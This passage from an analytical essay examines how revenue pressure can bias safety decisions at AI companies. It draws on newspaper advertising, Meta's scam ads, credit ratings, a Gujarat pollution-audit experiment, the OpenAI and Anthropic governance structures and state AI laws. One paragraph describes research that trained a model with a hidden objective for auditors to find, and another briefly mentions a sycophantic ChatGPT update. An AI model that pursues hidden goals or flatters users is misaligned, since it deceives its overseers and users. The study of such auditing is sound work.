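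Carmakers do not choose where to advertise at random either. They probably advertise more in newspapers whose readers drive their cars, but those readers would want more news of a recall, so this should make the bias look smaller than it is. Local loyalty is harder to rule out, because a newspaper in a town with a car factory might go easy on the factory's owner, which might also advertise there. The researchers found that less coverage was associated with more fatal accidents, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

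Newspapers that competed with others for readers favored advertisers less, but competition with online platforms for advertising made newspapers favor them more. If chatbots behave similarly, competition for users would help protect ChatGPT's answers from this bias, while competition for advertisers would increase the risk of it.

### Separate newsrooms and advertising departments

Newspapers traditionally protect their coverage by separating the people who write it from the people who sell ads. Reporters answer to an editor, sales staff answer to a business manager, and sales staff may not promise advertisers favorable coverage. OpenAI similarly separates its ad system from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers.

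The separation between a newspaper's newsroom and its advertising business usually doesn't extend to the publisher, who appoints the editor, sets the newsroom's budget and sees the advertising accounts. In 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* published a special issue of its magazine about the Staples Center, a new sports arena, and agreed to share the profits with the arena. The journalists who produced the issue did not know about the deal. More than 300 of the paper's staff signed a protest, and the publisher apologized.

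An advertiser may not need to ask for favorable coverage, because editors can see the car ads in their own newspaper and know that losing a large account could mean fewer reporters. Large American newspapers generally had rules separating news from advertising during the years of the recall study, but their coverage still favored advertisers. Although the model that writes ChatGPT's answers has no budget, the executives who choose between versions of it have one to worry about.

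### Search engines and Meta's scam ads

While Google was still a university project, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

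They also saw that ads can reward a company for poor results. One large airline had bought an expensive ad that appeared when people searched for its name, because the search engine failed to list the airline's home page. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary. Similarly, a chatbot that fully answers a question may leave the user with less reason to click on an ad.

Brin and Page argued that bias toward advertisers would be very hard to detect, and wanted a transparent academic search engine as an alternative. Google began selling search ads two years later. It labels the ads and separates them from ordinary results, but outsiders cannot see what those results would look like if Google had no advertisers.

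Meta's treatment of scam ads is easier to examine because Reuters obtained internal documents about it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the two main articles, from November and December 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion.

Meta's software flagged many of these advertisers, but the company banned them only if the software estimated the chance of fraud at 95% or more. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, all of them could stay, and about 90 scammers would keep advertising to spare about 10 honest businesses. Meta charged suspected advertisers below the threshold more for their ads. This reduced the number of scam ads people saw, but Meta earned more from each one that remained.

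Meta was also more lenient with large advertisers. It blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some bigger spenders could be flagged more than 500 times without losing their accounts.

According to the documents, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, the limit allowed it to remove less than 4% of that income. Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, and noted that the income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

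Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters the documents gave a selective view. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

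Stone may well be right that the 10% figure is too high. His answer about the limit is less convincing, because the manager cited the limit when telling staff to be cautious.

The December article comes closer to showing cause and effect. Chinese companies bought more than $18 billion of ads from Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year, a reduction worth about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 sales. Then, after what one document calls a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive), the company asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

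Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Fortune (2025) reports that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact". A newspaper with a similar rule would let its sales department review critical articles before publication.

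AI companies make comparable choices when they enforce usage policies or screen advertisers. They must decide how sure to be before cutting off a paying customer, and they rarely publish that threshold.

### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to sell their ratings to investors. They then moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the company issuing the debt pays the agency to rate it. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

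Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to measure the effect of the new payment model. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978:

Effect of the switch = (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, after July 1974) − (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, before)

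Because Moody's charged issuers throughout, any change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings and canceled out when the two were compared. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers and about the same afterward. On average, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category, as if it had moved one bond in five up a full category. This cut the interest rate on an average bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving its issuer $51,000 a year. In the published version (2012), S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had the most to gain.

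However, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. A company that hires an agency has more reason to share private information with it. There is some evidence that agencies became better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that still charged investors. The study also covers only one change, made half a century ago, and the average effect it found was modest.

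The conflict was probably stronger in the market for mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A few large banks issued many of these securities and could move a lot of business from one agency to another. They could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the one whose rating they used. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

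The failed ratings alone do not prove that fees corrupted the agencies, because the collapse in house prices surprised almost everyone. But Moody's employees told the commission that the company focused more on revenue and market share after its shares began trading in 2000. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one agency, staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than staff who dealt with new business. The size of the difference between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades.

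Reforms after 2008 reduced some of these pressures but left issuers in charge of hiring:

- **Payment in advance.** Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the agencies in 2008 that required banks to pay upfront. An agency could then earn a fee even if the bank preferred another agency's rating.
- **Limits on other services.** The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted what else an agency could sell to the companies it rated. It also created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to examine the agencies every year.
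- **Assignment by an outside board.** The Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency gave the first rating to each complex security. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

Returning to investor-paid ratings would create other conflicts. An investor who owns a bond wants a high rating, while one betting against it wants a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to scrutinize the rating.

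The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model by arguing that even during the crisis, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ones. But agencies can rank securities correctly and still rate them all too highly. Investors who bought top-rated securities expected almost no defaults, so a correct ranking alone was of little use to them.

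### The Gujarat auditing experiment

Companies also hire and pay the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other work auditors could do for companies they audit. The act also created a board that decides who may audit public companies and can fine those who do it badly. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

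Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that companies hired their own auditors in every audit market they knew of. They tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to pay private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

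The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
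3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also secretly rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit without exceeding it.

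| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

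More honest audits also led to cleaner plants. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

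The estimated drop in plants' pollution is less certain than the estimated improvement in audit honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system strongly influence the pollution estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it by almost half. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, although the researchers had not randomized their timing. They also argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Bribes can easily undermine a higher fee if nobody checks the results, and rechecks give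 auditors only a weak incentive if plants can still choose a lenient one.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300. Two years may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who rechecked their work.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted fixed fees for auditors and random assignment, which software now carries out. But as of 2019 it had not begun on-site rechecks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the research. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible. Two other states considered similar systems but made no changes.

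India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits commissioned by a project's owner, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. Debadityo Sinha, who leads work on climate and ecosystems at the Indian organization Vidhi Legal, warned in Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) that the agency in charge could give in to pressure from industry or government if it was not independent.

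### Which parts could carry over to tests of AI models

AI companies usually choose their outside testers and decide how much time and access they get. Even an unpaid tester may want the company to invite it back. The Gujarat experiment addressed a similar problem, though Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

| Part of the Gujarat system | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
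|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body draws the tester from an approved list | Few organizations have the necessary skills |
| Central payment | Companies pay into a fund, which pays testers a fixed fee | A low fee would pay for only a superficial test |
| Rechecks | A second team repeats some of the tests | Results depend on the testers' skill |
| Accuracy payments | Testers earn more when rechecks confirm their results | Testers may neglect dangers that are hard to measure |

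Central payment should be the easiest part to copy. The fund would have to pay enough for a thorough test, and companies would still have to give testers proper access. Otherwise, a company could hinder a tester it didn't want by delaying the tester's login.

Random assignment would need some changes for AI. The public body could draw separately from specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings, because they need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they could also make testers too friendly with the company. Gujarat's older rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant.

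The public body would also need to be independent of government departments that buy AI. If the Pentagon drew the names, for example, a supplier in dispute with it would have little reason to trust the draw.

Rechecks would be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a company can save an exact copy of a model for a second team, while pollution changes from day to day. But finding a dangerous ability takes skill and time, so an honest tester can miss something that a better one finds. This happened with GPT-4, when testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

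Missed dangers also make rechecks a weaker deterrent. A tester who cares only about money has no reason to write a falsely reassuring report if

q × d × L > g

where q is the chance of a recheck, d is the chance that the recheck exposes the problem, L is what the tester loses if caught, and g is what it gains by pleasing the company. Suppose losing its place on the approved list would cost a tester $10 million. With Gujarat's 20% recheck rate and a recheck that always exposes the problem, the tester should resist any reward below $2 million. If the recheck succeeds only half the time, that figure falls to $1 million, and the public body would have to recheck 40% of reports to restore it.

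Another way to check testers is to give them a model with a known problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, and three found the objective. A public body could use such models to check testers, although a tester who finds a planted problem may still miss a natural one.

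Industrial plants in Gujarat cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. Similarly, more honest tests of AI models would have little effect on releases if companies could ignore the results without consequences.

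## Company structures meant to protect safety decisions from revenue

Honest tests of an AI model achieve little if the people who act on the results are under pressure to launch the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power to people who do not answer to investors. How much protection this offers depends on who can appoint and remove those people, what they can block and what information they get.

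| | OpenAI's foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Role in choosing the company's directors | Appoints all of them | Elects a majority |
| Power over releases | Its safety committee can halt them | None directly, only through the directors it elects |
| Information | The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and gets the directors' papers | Advance notice of some major actions, at least before the share listing |
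| Who chooses its members | Its existing board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Financial stake in the company | About 26% after the 2025 restructuring | None |

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that sells ChatGPT. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

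Both attorneys general set conditions for not objecting to the new plan, most fully in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The foundation's board appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds for release. On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

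That rule is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may balance safety against profit. But it applies only if someone decides that a question is about safety. A model that could help make a biological weapon clearly raises a safety question. But some testers saw ChatGPT's sycophantic update as a matter of tone, and OpenAI could treat ad targeting as an ordinary business decision. In such cases, directors could consider revenue without breaking the rule.

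The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning who does not sit on the board of the business. He can attend all the board's meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, so OpenAI would find it hard to launch a major model without his knowledge. However, the conditions do not give the committee its own testing staff, so it may depend on OpenAI's employees to tell it what a model can do.

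The foundation is also less separate from the business than its legal powers suggest. At the time of the restructuring, all its other directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions required at least one more of them to serve only on the foundation's board within a year. The foundation's wealth also depends on the value of its stake in OpenAI, although its directors do not personally own that stake.

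OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its rights. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But the foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

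### The November 2023 board crisis

The nonprofit had tried to use its control on November 17, 2023, when its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal right to do this, and no investor had a seat on it.

Within days of Altman's removal, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

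The directors had explained very little, which weakened their position by giving employees few reasons to support them. But even a good explanation might not have been enough, because the board could dismiss the chief executive but could not run the company if the staff and the main supplier of computing power left with him.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts could be true, since directors who distrust the chief executive's information cannot oversee safety properly. Kolter's right to attend meetings would help here,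 at least for decisions that reach the board.

The crisis also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The plan was to take away much of the power the nonprofit had tried to use in the crisis.

The safety committee might succeed where the 2023 board failed, because employees give up much less when one model is delayed for a month than when they lose a popular leader. Long or repeated delays would be harder to enforce, since they could reduce the value of employees' shares and lead customers to switch to rivals.

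### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove most of the board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the four trustees serving in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
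- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body may be well qualified to choose sensible directors but less qualified to judge whether a test has missed a dangerous ability.

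The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but trustees who hope to join the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before taking a job there would remove most of that incentive.

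Reports differ on what the trust can block. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions. Anthropic filed its prospectus a few days later. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. The trust therefore seems to exercise its power mainly through the directors it elects.

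Even that power depends on filling the trust's board seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats in early October, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

### How shareholders can change the trust

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the original arrangement. The trustees could agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, as AI became more powerful.

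This last option protects investors from trustees who behave badly, but it could also let investors remove trustees who are too cautious. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this concern when much of the arrangement was still secret. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement with its October 2026 prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

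The share listing moved voting power away from outside investors. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains, the company now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others, including founders | 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1%, from one share |
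| T | The trust | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to release a model sooner by voting out its directors. The founders also use their share to choose who fills the board seats the trust does not control. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes.

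The founders may now be a greater threat to the trust's independence than outside investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trust is supposed to check these people's decisions, and many of them own shares. The arrangement could rescue the company from incompetent trustees, but it gives less protection if executives and staff all want to launch a model the trustees consider unsafe.

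Because one group controls most of Anthropic's board seats, Nasdaq exempts the company from some of its usual rules on independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. With the listing, Anthropic also set up a board committee on safety and risk, made up of two directors elected by the trust: Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

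Public benefit status gives safety decisions limited protection. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue directors for neglecting the company's stated purpose, but shareholders in a listed company can if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's [closing price of $88.91 on November 20], the threshold is about 22,500 shares, so a wealthy person worried about safety could buy the right to sue. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects most decisions that informed directors make without a personal conflict of interest.

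Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which the company blacked out in the published contracts. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $10 billion of conditional financing from Google remained available after the listing. Anthropic could lose some of that money if a long safety delay caused it to miss a target. It could avoid this by negotiating a clause that extends the deadline whenever it delays a model for safety reasons.

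### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable outside body with power over their AI models. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Google DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Meta has an Oversight Board of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts are binding, but the board does not approve AI releases.

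Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which he also controls.

Founders with a majority of the votes can accept lower profits for safety without fear that shareholders will replace them, but they can also choose not to. Zuckerberg had that freedom when Meta limited how much revenue its staff could give up to fight scam ads. Anthropic's founders now have similar protection from shareholders, though the trust still elects most of the board that oversees them.

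### What the trust and the committee did in 2026

There seems to be no public record of OpenAI's safety committee halting or delaying a release in 2026, or of its role in the Pentagon agreement or the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

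This silence is hard to interpret. A committee that never intervenes might be weak, or executives might fix problems in advance because they know it could say no. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which is true by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, changed and delayed each year, without naming the models. The agreement with California already requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission.

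Anthropic's 2025 safety framework required the board to consult the trust before changing the framework. The trustees should therefore have been consulted before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which it did in February 2026, but there seems to be no public record of their advice or of any objection. There also seems to be no record of either for the six-week training delay in November, which Amodei announced himself.

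The trust's clearest public actions in 2026 were appointments, such as Narasimhan's to the board in April. The trust can also comment publicly each year, in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's new annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic produces the report, but a disagreement published in it would still be good evidence of the trust's independence.

### Release authority, pay and customer limits

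Companies can also let someone outside the product teams stop a release without having to prove that the model is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

The person with this power also needs an independent budget. After the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA set up a separate safety office, but investigators of the 2003 Columbia disaster found that its safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for funding. An AI company could guarantee its safety officer's budget for several years and require the board's consent to dismiss the officer.

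Such an officer would sometimes be wrong, and each mistake would be expensive. If every objection delays a model by two weeks at a cost of $250 million, and one objection in 20 prevents an accident, the delays cost $5 billion per accident prevented. That is worth spending to prevent a catastrophe but not a minor accident, so the power to stop a release should apply mainly to severe dangers.

**Separating advertising from training** would extend the barrier OpenAI has already put between its ad system and the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that the company ranks users' trust first and revenue last in its internal decisions. To make that ranking easier to check, OpenAI could keep advertising staff out of release meetings and exclude ad revenue when comparing model versions. An auditor could then check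 meeting records and data access logs for breaches.

The most senior executives would still know how much the ads earn, as newspaper publishers do.

**Pay tied to safety** has precedents elsewhere. In 2024 Microsoft began linking part of its top executives' pay to cybersecurity, and Boeing based 60% of the annual bonus score in its airliner business on safety and quality. At an AI company, such a bonus could reward only safety work that the company can measure.

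A $5 million safety bonus would also be small beside what some executives already own. According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 closing price. A 1% fall in the share price would cost each founder more than $200 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the same fall would still reduce the value of the rest by about $43 million, so the bonus would hardly change their incentive to protect the share price.

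Requiring executives to keep their shares for several years after a major release would probably work better, because they would have less to gain from a launch that succeeded at first but later went wrong. But it would not make them take harm to society into account.

**Limiting reliance on any one customer** could make it easier for a company to refuse a dangerous request. It might, for example, cap each customer's share of its revenue at 10%. Anthropic already met that limit in the first nine months of 2026, but this did not protect it from the Pentagon, which could influence what its other customers bought.

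A similar limit can apply to investors. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%. But Amazon also sells Claude and supplies Anthropic's computing power, which gives it influence beyond its shares. Cash reserves and alternative suppliers would probably give Anthropic more freedom to say no than any fixed cap on ownership.

### Hitzig's alternatives for advertising

Zoë Hitzig, the economist who resigned from OpenAI over its ads, proposed three remedies in her *New York Times* essay. They could work separately or together.

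Her first proposal is to fund free access with a surcharge on businesses that use AI to do valuable work that employees once did, such as generating valuation reports for a property company. American telephone companies similarly pay into a fund that makes service affordable for poor and rural households.

OpenAI's recent revenue was $10 billion a quarter, so replacing $3 billion a year of advertising would take a surcharge of about 8% on everything else it sells. Many businesses could probably afford that, but some would switch to a rival without the surcharge, so it would work better as an industry-wide rule. Unlike Hitzig's other proposals, the surcharge would remove the financial incentive created by ads.

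Hitzig would also accept advertising if people outside management had binding power over how the company used personal data. She cited Meta's Oversight Board and German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Representatives of an AI company's users could vote on ad targeting, but they would need access to internal records to detect manipulation.

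Her third proposal is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interests. She cites MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide whether to share their health data with researchers. ChatGPT's users could similarly decide whether OpenAI may use their conversations to choose ads. This would protect their privacy better than a company promise, but OpenAI would still have a reason to make ChatGPT more engaging or more likely to mention products.

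### Whether to treat AI companies as ordinary profit-seekers

Some critics argue that the public should treat AI companies like any other business, however unusual their structure. Building leading models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, which come mostly from investors and technology companies that expect a return. A company that gives up too much profit will lose their support and fall behind. On this view, structures such as the trust survive only because they have not yet interfered with profit, and they may persuade politicians that regulation is unnecessary.

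The 2023 crisis supports this argument, because employees and an investor defeated a board with full legal authority. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause also fits. The critics have more trouble explaining why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing billions of dollars. They could reply that the refusal improved its reputation with customers and staff, but this would have been a very risky strategy for a company interested only in profit.

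Before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky argued in *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that shareholders could sue an ordinary company for holding back a profitable but dangerous model. He said an AI company's final decisions should rest with people who are legally free to put humanity first. He also advised companies to choose investors and employees who would accept such decisions. OpenAI's board lacked that kind of support in 2023, when employees and investors pressed it to reinstate Sam Altman after it fired him. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

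Karnofsky suggested asking whether a company could justify a supposedly public-spirited decision "by just wanting to commercialize successfully". Many safety measures don't distinguish public-spirited motives from commercial ones, because a safer chatbot is also easier to sell. Decisions that cost the company money are more informative. The refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence that executives' motives matter, but there is no comparable public case of the trust or OpenAI's committee overruling executives on safety.

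Motives can change, and founders eventually leave. Anthropic's Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust will then have to restrain executives who may not share the founders' views, and shareholders will have a larger say in electing the other directors.

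## Laws, contracts and liability as checks on commercial pressure

Laws bind an AI company more firmly than its own safety framework, which it can rewrite. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most management of AI risks was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn companies' practices into legal duties. Outside rules can make careless decisions more expensive for a company. They can also reduce the business it loses by being cautious, because its rivals must follow the same rules.

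### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

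New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The table combines two law firms' comparisons, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
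| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules specific to AI | Yes | No | Yes |

California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. This makes it riskier for companies to ignore promises they have published, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. There is no evidence that the law caused this, and Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

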